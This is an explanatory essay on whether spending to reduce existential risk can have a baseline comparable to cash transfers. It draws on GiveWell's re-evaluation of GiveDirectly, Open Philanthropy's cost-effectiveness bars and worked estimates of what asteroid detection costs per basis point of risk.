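# Can existential-risk spending have a baseline like cash transfers?

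## What a baseline is for, and why existential risk makes one hard to find

In charity evaluation, a baseline is a programme or value that donors and researchers compare other spending against. Global health has for years used cash given to poor households. Spending to prevent human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, has no agreed baseline. In *What's the GiveDirectly of longtermism & existential risk?* (November 2021), Nathan Young asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest one. The question came from a tweet by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The title refers to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to very poor households with no conditions attached, and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

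Young admired GiveDirectly because it had room for much more money, spent what it had well, used simple processes, and helped in a way that most people could see. He wanted an organisation with the same qualities for the long-term future, one that could be a donor's last resort. An organisation could have all these qualities without being the best available, and even quite an ordinary one can be a useful baseline.

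In *Show Them the Money*, the economists Christopher Blattman and Paul Niehaus (2014) reported that giving a family in Rwanda a pregnant cow, with training and support, could cost the charity Heifer International $3,000. The same sum would give ten poor families $300 each. A cow surely helps its owner, but a donor who has the cash comparison in mind will ask whether it helps more than the ten grants would. Blattman and Niehaus, who co-founded GiveDirectly and so is not a neutral party, likened cash to an index fund, a bundle of shares that nobody actively manages. Investors judge paid fund managers by whether they beat such a fund.

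### Fallback, yardstick and funding bar

A baseline can serve as a fallback, a yardstick or a funding bar. A fallback is where a donor's money goes when they find nothing better. A yardstick is a unit of comparison, which lets an evaluator call another programme "six times" as good. A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness a funder will accept. GiveWell (2026), which researches global health charities, uses the good that cash does for people in poverty as its yardstick, but its bar was six times that as of May 2026.

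A programme can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose a charity builds underground shelters and could spend $5 billion on them before its results per dollar fell. A funder with $300 million a year can always leave spare money there, so the shelters work as a fallback. They also work as a yardstick, since the funder can describe any other project as a multiple of shelters. But they can fail as a funding bar. Suppose that this year the funder receives $300 million worth of applications, all from projects at least twenty times as good per dollar as shelters. A funder using shelters as its bar would also accept a project only five times as good as shelters. It should refuse that project, because every dollar the project took would come from something at least four times as good.

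A funder might also be able to support a four-person laboratory that is thirty times as good as the shelters but can use only $2 million a year. The laboratory would be a decent standard for judging other grants as long as its staff stayed. It would not work as a fallback for unspent money, because it would have all it could use by 3 January.

In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, the charity analysts SoGive proposed a bar for existential-risk projects. A commenter asked why donors should not start with the most cost-effective project and work down the list until the money ran out. SoGive's researcher replied that a donor can use a bar to decide when to stop early. If too few projects pass, the donor can keep the remaining money and wait for better ones. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has reasoned similarly about its "last dollar",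 the least effective grant it expects ever to make, which earlier grants ought to beat. The researcher's reply seems right, but the funder then has to guess what projects will turn up later. The commenter also doubted that anyone could set such a bar before estimating the cost-effectiveness of many real projects.

### Counting risk in basis points

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A decade of world war, however terrible, would not meet this definition if humanity recovered.

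Writers define existential risk differently, so a price for reducing it under one definition doesn't apply under another. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (Linchuan Zhang, 2021) counts any catastrophe that permanently costs Earth-originating life more than half of the value it could have achieved. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, posted in 2026 but written some years earlier for SoGive) considers only extinction, for simplicity. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) includes the collapse of civilisation.

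Any single programme is likely to remove only a very small amount of risk, so people count in basis points. A basis point is an absolute change of one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.01%. The philosopher David Thorstad warns in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people usually talk about risk reduction in relative terms instead. A relative cut of 10% takes a risk of 80% down to 72%, a drop of 800 basis points, but it takes a risk of 20% down to 18%, a drop of 200. Readers therefore need to know the starting level to tell how much risk "a 10% reduction" removes.

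If a programme costs $1 billion and lowers existential risk from 10% to 9.9%, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. The programme therefore costs $100 million per basis point, and a lower figure is better.

That $100 million is an average. Suppose the first $500 million bought 8 of the basis points and the next $500 million bought 2. The early money cost $62.5 million per basis point and the later money $250 million. A donor who arrives now should expect something like the later price, or worse. Marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar achieves, and a baseline has to measure this because a new donor is always spending the next dollar. Zhang confirmed to a reader that his question was about marginal spending. A programme has room for more funding if it can absorb much more money before its results per dollar fall sharply.

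A cost per basis point also depends heavily on the period over which the risk is measured. SoGive considered a case in which humanity could last at most another 800,000 years and faces the same risk in every century. For the present century, it used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. If that risk never fell, extinction within the 8,000 centuries would be practically certain. SoGive calculated that lowering this cumulative risk by one basis point would require cutting the risk per century to about 11 in 10,000, a reduction of some 1,656 basis points. Most proposed prices seem to refer to risk over this century, though SoGive found that many were unclear about the period.

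### One world and no control group

Aid researchers can observe the outcomes they care about. In northern Uganda, a Catholic development organisation gave very poor women a $150 grant, business training and follow-up visits from aid workers. A research team that included Blattman measured how the programme did without the visits. The visits raised the women's profits but cost more than twice as much as the grant, so the organisation looked for a cheaper way to provide them.

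Nobody can run that comparison on existential risk, because a randomised trial would need spare worlds, as NunoSempere points out. To tell a 10% risk from a 9.9% risk by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher would need about 1.4 million worlds with the $1 billion programme and as many without it.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives does not help either. If the programme works exactly as its backers hope, humanity has a 90.1% chance of getting through the period. If it does nothing, the chance is 90%. A historian who later finds that humanity survived should therefore raise the odds that the programme worked by a factor of only about 1.001. If humanity does not survive, there may be nobody left to assess the programme. This is what Bostrom meant when he wrote that existential risk leaves no room for trial and error.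 Carl Sagan had made the same point about apocalyptic predictions in a line that Beard and colleagues quote: they are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

So the estimates have to be indirect. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, and the methods behind them. The historical record can help where milder versions of a disaster have already occurred. Bostrom says that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. The record also cannot include any event that would have prevented present-day observers from existing, however likely that event was. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow.

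Where historical data are lacking, researchers build models, and the resulting estimates can differ enormously. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of scientists who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. If estimates of the cost per basis point differed by that much, they could range from $100 to $1 billion.

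A funder cannot yet settle such disputes by adopting the starting figure of the best short-term forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, checked how accurate participants had been in a tournament it held in 2022. The 169 participants were experts in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. By the time of the check, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with what a participant believed about the long-term risks. More of the questions come due in 2030.

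A funder with a fixed budget needs at least a ranking of projects, and ranking very different projects requires some common unit. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), argues that quantifying a risk matters only when the result would change a decision, and that an action that lowers risk with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This is a fair caution against calculation for its own sake, but it is less useful to a funder with a fixed budget, for whom every grant has the downside of using money that could have funded another.

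The usual fallback is to measure an intermediate outcome that should lower risk, such as the number of respirators stored or researchers trained. Experiments on these outcomes are possible, at least in principle. NunoSempere suggests that a research fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely turned down, pooling results over several years to get a large enough sample. But he also notes that these counts aren't enough when a funder has to decide how many trained researchers are worth one new law. The funder must then again judge how much each reduces existential risk.

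These difficulties probably help explain why, as Eevee (2023) complained in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, nobody was publicly rating existential-risk charities the way GiveWell rates health charities. A forum writer called Larks replied that he had done a version of the job for many years, but that it had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and he had never been sure how many people it helped. SoGive, a charity evaluator, found no clearly reliable way for an outsider to estimate how much risk one project had removed, so it suggested applying a bar to whole categories of work instead.

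### Five tests for a candidate

Cash is a demanding model to copy, and no existential-risk programme is likely to match it on every count. NunoSempere found this out with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects of this kind. He had been keen to use the fund as his reference point and gave up the idea. Its returns fell steeply as it spent more, which made it a "moving target", and its bets might pay off in one year and fail in another, so that its value could plausibly differ a hundredfold between the two. His reasons, put together with Young's criteria, suggest five things to ask of any candidate:

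- Measured effect: has anyone observed what the programme achieves, even if only as an intermediate outcome, and how long is the step from there to lower risk?
- Known cost: can a donor find out what a unit of that effect costs, including the next unit?
- Room for more funding: could the programme take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars more at something near its present results?
- Agreement that it does good: would people who disagree about which risks matter most still accept that the programme helps, or do some of them think it could make things worse?
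- Stable value: will a dollar given next year do about as much as a dollar given today?

How much each test matters depends on what the baseline is used for. A fallback is useless without room for more funding, and it also needs broad agreement, because donors send money there by default and without looking closely. A yardstick can be tiny, but its value can't change from year to year, because every multiple that evaluators express in it would change too. A funding bar should change with how much money the funder has and what else that money could buy.

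## Cash transfers: how the global health baseline works and how it has changed

GiveDirectly's main programme sends a single payment of about $1,000 to each household in a very poor village. It runs in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda, and the money arrives by mobile phone. Staff tell people that no second payment will follow. To use this programme as a benchmark, GiveWell needed a measure that would also work for vaccines and malaria nets, which it calls a unit of value. One unit is the benefit to one person of doubling their consumption (the goods and services they use) for one year.

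### From $1 million to units of value

GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) works through the calculation for all five countries, and Rwanda is the middle case. If a donor gives $1 million for Rwanda, about 85% of it reaches households, which is enough to give $1,100 each to 773 households. The average household has 4.3 people, so the money reaches 3,323 people.

Each person's share is about $256, but prices in rural Rwanda are low, so it buys what $715 would have bought in the United States in 2017. Economists call money adjusted in this way international dollars. Before the transfer, a typical recipient consumed 533 international dollars' worth of goods and services a year. GiveWell assumes that people consume 57% of the transfer in the first year and save or invest the rest. That raises their consumption that year by 407 international dollars, or 76%.

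A rise of 76% should count for a little less than a doubling. GiveWell takes the natural logarithm of 1.76, which is 0.57, because it assumes that an extra dollar helps a person less the more they already have. It then multiplies this by 1.44, so that a doubling equals 1, and gets 0.82 units per person, or 2,723 units for everyone the money reached.

GiveWell assumes that households consume 40% of their savings from the transfer in the second year, and that this gain then shrinks by a fifth each year until the tenth. In Rwanda this means about 123 international dollars per person in year two and 21 in year ten. GiveWell also discounts later gains by 4% a year and allows for the slow growth in consumption that people would have had without the transfer. On these assumptions, years two to ten are worth 134% of year one, which brings the total to 6,374 units. GiveWell then subtracts a tenth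 because better-off households seem to gain more from cash, which leaves 5,736.

It then adds 3,630 units for benefits to neighbours who received nothing, 837 for deaths averted, and 818 for smaller effects such as less illness, net of losses to fraud. The total is 11,021 units, or 0.011 per dollar. GiveWell had previously estimated the value of cash at roughly 0.0033 units per dollar, so the new estimate for Rwanda was 3.3 times the old one.

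The calculations are correct apart from two errors in the published tables, neither of which affects the result. One table lists 850 households where the calculation needs 773, and another gives Rwanda's first-year rise as 70%, although the figures below it are based on 76%. The assumptions about later years matter much more. About 31% of the value that GiveWell credits to recipients falls in years four to ten, and GiveWell found no published trial of the programme that had followed people for that long.

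### The evidence behind the higher estimate

GiveWell announced the new figures in November 2024 in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers*, its first formal review of the evidence since 2019. GiveDirectly had not changed the programme. The table gives GiveWell's running estimate after each revision, as a multiple of the old estimate.

| Revision | Kenya | Rwanda | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
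| Old estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add benefits to neighbours | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Add fewer deaths | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Allow for poorer recipients | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Allow for longer-lasting gains | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Add other benefits and losses | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The largest revision was to the effect on neighbours, who GiveWell had assumed lost slightly when others received cash. It changed its mind mainly because of a trial in western Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which covered 653 villages. More than 10,500 poor households each received about $1,000, which together amounted to over 15% of the local economy's yearly output. About 18 months later, nearby households that had received nothing were consuming 13% more than similar households far away, a gain about as large as the recipients'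 own. Prices had risen by only 0.1%. The researchers estimated that each dollar given produced $2.50 of local economic activity.

Their explanation is that many village businesses have time to spare. If a miller has no customers for half the day, she can grind more grain without a new mill and without raising her prices. In a follow-up survey, shopkeepers were spending only about half their time on productive work, and 40% of small businesses said producing 10% more would cost them nothing extra.

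GiveWell accepted part of this result. It cut the 2.5 multiplier to 70% of its value to avoid counting the recipients' own gains twice. It then cut the remainder to 60% because it had doubts about the finding, to 75% of that because most of Rwanda is unlike western Kenya, and to 80% of that because richer neighbours probably gain most. This leaves 0.63, so GiveWell estimates that neighbours in Rwanda gain about 63% as much as recipients do.

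There were good reasons for caution. The trial could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, a multiplier of 1, the value expected if neighbours gained nothing. Four other studies of GiveDirectly's programme had found no effect on neighbours or a mildly harmful one. But the size of the cuts is a matter of judgement, and the last three together remove almost two thirds of the measured benefit. GiveDirectly (2024) objected that later work by the same researchers predicts larger multipliers in remote places, where GiveWell expects smaller ones. Adam Salisbury, who leads GiveWell's work on incomes, said in GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that this question was still his main uncertainty about the programme. A large trial in Malawi should help to answer it.

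The effect on deaths is large but adds less. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses data on more than 100,000 births from the same Kenyan experiment and finds 45% fewer deaths before the age of five. Women who received cash worked about half as much around the time of childbirth, and hospital births rose by 45%, which may explain the fall in deaths. The benefit faded quickly if the money came more than three months from the birth, which fits this explanation.

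GiveWell had seen a preliminary figure of 46% and halved it, partly because it implied that children in these very poor households were a third less likely to die than the average Kenyan child. Even the full 46% would not have changed the estimate much. GiveWell estimates that $1 million reaches households with about 466 children under five, about 23 of whom would otherwise die. The full effect would save about ten of them, at a cost of $100,000 per life, compared with $3,000 to $5,500 for GiveWell's top-recommended health charities.

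The estimate is most likely to change again because of new evidence on how long the gains last. Unpublished results from Kenya suggest that recipients were still spending 12% more than comparable households five to seven years later, almost as large a gain as at the first follow-up. If GiveWell took this result at face value, Rwanda's score would rise from 3.3 to 4.8. GiveWell has given it little weight so far because other researchers have not yet scrutinised it and a similar programme in Uganda showed no remaining gain in consumption after nine years. This caution seems sensible, but it means that a single paper could again shift the estimated value of cash by almost half.

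### A benchmark without a programme

The re-evaluation created a problem because GiveWell had defined cash as 1 and expressed everything else as a multiple of it. If cash was three times as good as GiveWell had thought, a vaccination programme rated at "12 times cash" would fall to "4 times cash", even though nobody had learned anything new about vaccination.

For a year GiveWell kept the old number and told readers to think of it as its pre-2024 estimate of what cash did in Kenya. A reader called Jonas suggested a fixed unit of "cash value" that would leave out the effects on neighbours. In November 2025 GiveWell (2025) adopted something close to this. The benchmark is now the cost of doubling consumption for a year for someone who lives on 2.15 international dollars a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set it. The new benchmark leaves out any effect on health, deaths or the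 wider economy.

A person at that line consumes about 785 international dollars a year. GiveWell's figures for Kenya and Rwanda imply that one US dollar buys as much there as 2.4 to 2.8 international dollars, so doubling that person's consumption for a year costs roughly $280 to $330. That comes to between 0.0030 and 0.0036 units per dollar, in line with the "approximately 0.003" that GiveWell reports. The old benchmark had almost the same value, so programmes could keep their existing scores. GiveWell says this similarity is part of the reason it chose the new benchmark.

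GiveDirectly's actual programme now scores about 3 to 4 on a scale that it used to define. New evidence can change that score without changing other programmes' scores. The multiples may still not be perfectly fair to cash or to the programmes compared with it. Jonas also pointed out that GiveWell counted benefits to neighbours for cash but not for most health programmes. Chandler Brotak of GiveWell replied that health programmes probably have smaller effects of this kind, because they do not bring a large sum to a whole village at once, but that GiveWell had not yet looked into this properly.

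The funding bar moves separately from the benchmark. GiveWell (2026) tries to set the bar so that it can fund every opportunity it finds above that level, so the bar falls when GiveWell expects more money. GiveWell lowered it from 8 times the benchmark in November 2025 to 6 times in 2026, and estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants this year that it would not otherwise have made. Most of its money goes to grants well above the bar, and GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants averaged about 16 times the benchmark.

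GiveDirectly's standard programme still falls short of the bar, but no longer by much. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) describes a grant of about $4.6 million, made in November 2025, to test three variants. In Malawi, local businesses get grants before their customers get cash, so that the businesses can stock up. In Mozambique, the money goes mainly to young adults in an extremely poor district, and in Uganda it arrives as villages get a new footbridge. GiveWell's best guesses for the three are 6, 5 and 4 times the benchmark, and GiveDirectly's are 8, 8 and 6 times.

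### Cash against a nutrition programme in Rwanda

Most comparisons with cash are made in spreadsheets, using evidence from different places and years. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2021) reports a field comparison, in 248 Rwandan villages, between cash and Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme that Catholic Relief Services ran with money from USAID, the American aid agency. Gikuriro taught families about nutrition, hygiene and farming, set up savings groups, and gave out seeds and small livestock. Both programmes were for poor households with young children or pregnant women, and for households with malnourished children.

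To compare Gikuriro with cash transfers at equal cost, the researchers needed to know Gikuriro's cost per household, which they couldn't know until the program ended. They estimated it in advance at about $119 and randomly assigned villages to receive transfers of several sizes around that figure. They also included a much larger transfer, which GiveDirectly expected to be the most cost-effective.

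| Villages | What households received | Final cost per household reached |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Nothing (control group) | None |
| 74 | Gikuriro | $142 |
| 22 | $41 in cash | $66 |
| 22 | $84 in cash | $111 |
| 22 | $117 in cash | $145 |
| 34 | $532 in cash | $567 |

Gikuriro cost $124 per eligible household, counting those that did not take part. McIntosh and Zeitlin fitted a straight line through the results from the cash villages and used it to estimate the effect of a transfer that cost the same amount per household. The comparison changed little when they fitted curves instead or left out one transfer size at a time.

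After 13 months, Gikuriro had roughly doubled household savings but had not significantly improved any of the study's main outcomes, which included consumption, dietary variety, wealth, children's growth and anaemia. Cash of equal cost did not measurably improve children's growth or diets either. But households in the Gikuriro villages consumed about 19% less than they would have with the cash, a statistically significant difference. The cash also cut debts by 73% and increased productive assets, such as tools and animals, by 30%.

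The large transfer did more. It raised consumption and wealth, made diets 12% more varied, and slightly improved children's growth. Two of 1,200 children died in those villages, against 13 of 2,596 in the control group, though there were too few deaths to conclude much from the difference.

This was a poor result for Gikuriro, but the trial was short. The programme started slowly, and most families had been in it for only eight or nine months when the researchers returned. Better farming and hygiene might bring benefits later. The trial also could not show whether a donor should prefer more savings or less debt. McIntosh and Zeitlin note that the savings groups paid about 5% a year while loans cost 22% or more, which suggests that families who used their cash to pay off debt chose well.

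Cash suited this comparison because the researchers could vary the amount, offering $84 or $532 per household, without changing the kind of programme. It is fairly easy to picture half a vaccination campaign but not half a new law, and a baseline that comes in only one size is hard to match with anything else.

### The thing to beat or the thing to scale

In *Cash transfers should be the default, not just the benchmark*, Yolande Wright (2023), a vice president at GiveDirectly, argues that donors have come to treat cash as the "thing to beat" when they should see it as the "thing to scale". Her complaint is roughly that if a programme loses to cash, it seems odd for a donor to note the result and then design another programme. She says cash probably makes up less than 5% of official development aid, though nobody tracks the exact amount.

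Cash remains an excellent fallback because it can absorb large sums. In 2024 GiveDirectly expected to deliver about $84 million in Africa that year and said that it could deliver about $1.4 billion over the following three years at the same quality or better. Its largest project so far suggests that this was realistic. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a $198 million programme that is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi about $700 each.

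Wright has a strong case against programmes like Gikuriro, at least on the evidence of its first year, but a weaker one against the programmes that GiveWell funds. By GiveWell's estimates, $1 million moved from a programme at 8 times the benchmark to cash at 3.3 times would do less than half as much good. For this reason, GiveWell has not directed marginal funding to GiveDirectly since 2015.

Those estimates depend on how much a year of doubled consumption is worth compared with saving a life. GiveWell (2025) normally counts saving a life as worth about 100 such years, a figure it bases on surveys of donors, staff and people in Kenya and Ghana. Some donors, and some of the people the programmes serve, value income more highly. When GiveWell assesses programmes that raise incomes, it now uses a ratio of 50. A programme that only saves lives and scores 8 at the usual ratio would score 4 at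 a ratio of 50, close to GiveDirectly's score in Malawi. No trial can settle which ratio is right, so a reasonable donor could agree with all of GiveWell's findings and still prefer to scale up cash.

### The 100x bar

Open Philanthropy had a harder comparison to make than GiveWell because it also paid for scientific research and for policy work in the United States. It therefore used a dollar given to an average American as its unit. *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, published by Open Philanthropy, explains how it placed cash transfers on that scale.

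The average American had an income of about $34,000 a year, and the average GiveDirectly recipient about $290. So $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads of about 10%, the incomes of about 106 recipients. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling is worth the same, and cash to the very poor does about 100 times as much good as cash to an average American. A campaign that cost $1 million would have to raise American incomes by $100 million to do as much good as giving that $1 million to the very poor. Open Philanthropy called this standard the "100x bar".

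The figure of 100 depends heavily on the logarithm, under which a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income. If the value fell more slowly, with the square root of income, someone with a hundredth of the income would get 10 times as much from a dollar, and the bar would be 10x. If it fell faster, with income to the power of 1.5, the bar would be 1,000x. Open Philanthropy acknowledged credible arguments for giving high incomes more or less weight than the logarithm does.

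Open Philanthropy adopted the cash bar in 2015 because it thought cash transfers could absorb very large sums at any time in the next couple of decades. If so, it could always fall back on cash, and no grant that did less good would be worth making. This reasoning works only while a funder expects to run out of better options, and by the end of 2018 that looked less likely. GiveWell had found charities that it thought were 5 to 15 times as good as cash, with room for about $290 million more in funding. Open Philanthropy concluded that the relevant bar was closer to 1,000x.

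Open Philanthropy looked at 33 of its larger grants, worth $73 million in total, for which staff had made rough cost-effectiveness estimates beforehand. All 33 had cleared the 100x bar, but only eight reached 1,000x. These estimates were probably too high, since the staff who made them were usually already inclined to recommend the grant.

Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the foundation has kept the scale and moved the bar several times. It lowered the bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x because it expected much more money to be available in future (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It puts 1,000x at roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. That is only a little above GiveWell's score for cash, although the conversion assumes a set of grants that mainly improve health.

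GiveWell and Coefficient Giving assessed a sample of each other's grants in 2025. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Many of Coefficient Giving's grants were for policy work or research, where there is less trial evidence and more room for judgement. For the conversion between the two organisations' estimates, Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and settled on what it calls a "fudge factor" of 1.6.

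When Open Philanthropy wrote about the 1,000x bar, it had already stopped applying its cash benchmark to all of its giving, because of "considerations relating to animals and future generations". Funders can use the logarithm of income to compare a pay rise in Ohio with a grant in Malawi, but not to value the chance that there will be people in 500 years. GiveWell's new benchmark suggests that existential-risk funders could use the basis point as their unit without first finding a programme to represent it. They would still lack the trials that help GiveWell estimate how many units a programme buys.

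## Asteroid detection: a risk that can be counted

Of all the ways to lower extinction risk, asteroid detection looks most like cash transfers. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, they can count those they have found, and NASA publishes what the search costs. Few people object to it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which six in ten Americans said that monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA.

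### Counting craters and counting the sky

Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from the craters left by past impacts. A crater's width indicates roughly how big the object was, and the age of the surface shows how long the craters took to build up. The Moon is especially useful because it has no weather to wear craters away. Researchers estimate from this record that an asteroid at least 10 km across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth per century, or once in 150 million years. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, takes this figure from Toby Ord, along with a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century for objects between 1 and 10 km.

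Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids are still in orbit by searching part of the sky and extrapolating from what they find. They can check how complete their catalogue is by noting how often a telescope picks up an asteroid already in it. If 95 of the next 100 large asteroids it detects are already catalogued, roughly 5% are missing, or more if the missing ones are harder to see. Counting these asteroids also largely avoids the anthropic shadow, since an asteroid still in orbit cannot have prevented anyone from existing.

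Astronomers can find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth this century by tracking individual asteroids, but not from an average impact rate. Asteroids move predictably under gravity, so astronomers with good observations can calculate an orbit decades ahead. Soon after they discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, they calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability rose past 1% in January 2025, so NASA had to alert the rest of the government and the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the estimate to almost zero.

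This rise and fall is normal. Each new observation narrows the range of places where the asteroid could be on the date of the possible impact. While the Earth is still inside that range, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact goes up. Once the Earth falls outside the range, the probability drops sharply. For Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres across, radar measurements in March 2021 ruled out every impact that astronomers had still thought possible, including one in 2068, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026).

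Astronomers learned where the two asteroids were going, but did not change their course. Spaceguard, the search for large asteroids that NASA began in the 1990s, did the same on a larger scale. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing on Big Think, puts the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact at about 1 in 200 million per year before Spaceguard and less than 1 in 15 billion after it. The lower estimate does not itself make anyone safer, because a search saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that is going to hit and people can then do something about it.

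### Where "fourteen cents a life" comes from

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves used these early surveys as an example in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They wanted to show that society can do more good by protecting the far future than by buying bed nets, which they estimate save 0.025 lives per $100. The inputs below are theirs, except for the chance of impact, which comes from Newberry's report, their source for other assumptions about impacts.

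| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the surveys to 2012 | $71 million | Spending records |
| Asteroids of 10 km or more found | All, over 99% of the sky | Counted |
| Chance that one hits the Earth | 1 in 1.5 million per century | Estimated from past impacts |
| Chance of extinction if it does | 1% | Assumed |
| Cut in that chance if people have warning | 5% | Assumed |
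| Future people | 10¹⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ | Assumed |

The chance that the surveys would save humanity within a century is 1 in 1.5 million, times 1%, times 5%, or 1 in 3 billion. Spread over $71 million, that is about 5 in 10¹⁶ per $100. If 10¹⁸ people are still to come, each $100 saves about 500 lives in expectation, at 21 cents each. With 10¹⁴ future people, the most cautious of the three figures, saving a life costs about $2,100.

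*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reports the result as fourteen cents, the figure people tend to quote. The published inputs don't quite produce it. With 10¹⁸ future people, fourteen cents requires a chance of impact of about 1 in a million per century, an older figure that appears in other work on asteroids. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

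Even the cost of the surveys is uncertain. Newberry warns that the figure of about $70 million may leave some costs out, and uses $600 million as a reasonable total up to about 2019. If the surveys cost $600 million and there will be 10¹⁴ future people, saving a life costs $18,000, which makes the surveys several times less cost-effective than bed nets instead of about twice as cost-effective. Some of the $600 million probably went towards finding smaller asteroids, which Congress told NASA in 2005 to look for, so the cost of finding the large ones may lie between the two figures.

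The two percentages are guesses. Newberry calls the 5% a "place-holder value" and points out that nobody has ever averted an impact. The 1% is hard to estimate because the asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of all species, but humans live in almost every habitat and could store food. Scientists agree that a 1 km asteroid would be a catastrophe, but not on whether a 10 km one could kill everybody.

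### The price of a basis point

A price per basis point leaves out the number of future people. A chance of 1 in 3 billion is about 0.0000033 basis points, so the early surveys cost about $21 trillion per basis point if their total cost was $71 million, or $180 trillion if it was $600 million.

If we assume instead that a 10 km asteroid would certainly kill everyone and that a warning would certainly prevent it, the price falls from $21 trillion to about $11 billion per basis point. These two guesses can therefore change the answer by a factor of up to 2,000. Even on these generous assumptions, the surveys removed less than a hundredth of a basis point of risk. That was all the risk there was, so no amount of spending on asteroids could have removed a whole basis point.

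A baseline should measure how much the programme raises the chance of survival, so the 5% has to stay in. A funder who instead credited the surveys with the whole fall in estimated risk would get a figure some 20 times better. Newberry gives the remaining chance of a very large impact as 1 in 150 million per century, a hundredth of what it was. If 1% of such impacts would cause extinction, the surveys cost about $1.1 trillion per basis point of that fall. But if they had found an asteroid heading for the Earth, estimated risk would have risen sharply, and this method would have counted the surveys as harmful when they were most useful.

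### What is left to find

Astronomers have found an estimated 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of them and estimates that 50 remain. Astronomers had also found 11,373 asteroids more than 140 metres across and expected to find another 14,000, so they had found about 45% of the estimated total. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave a slightly lower share, about 40% of some 25,000 objects. Because the total is an estimate, the share can change even if astronomers find no new asteroids.

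Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, about two percentage points a year. At that pace, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s. Discoveries have recently slowed a little. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but discoveries in 2026 were running a few hundred behind those of 2025.

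NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, is meant to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres within five years, and 90% within 10 to 12. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but give off heat, which an infrared telescope can detect, and a telescope in space can look closer to the Sun than one on the ground. The mission's expected cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion after funding constraints forced NASA to delay it.

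In its 2026 review of large NASA projects, GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, put the mission's cost at $1,595.1 million and its committed launch date at June 2028, both unchanged from the baselines set in 2022. It also noted low cash reserves, faults in the detector system and trouble with the test chamber. NASA is still aiming to launch before the committed date, but no earlier than September 2027, according to its *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

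A 140-metre asteroid could wreck a city or a region but could not end humanity, so most of the $1.6 billion for NEO Surveyor buys protection from regional disasters. The mission may well be worth the money, but a donor who wants to reduce extinction risk should not count it as room for more funding.

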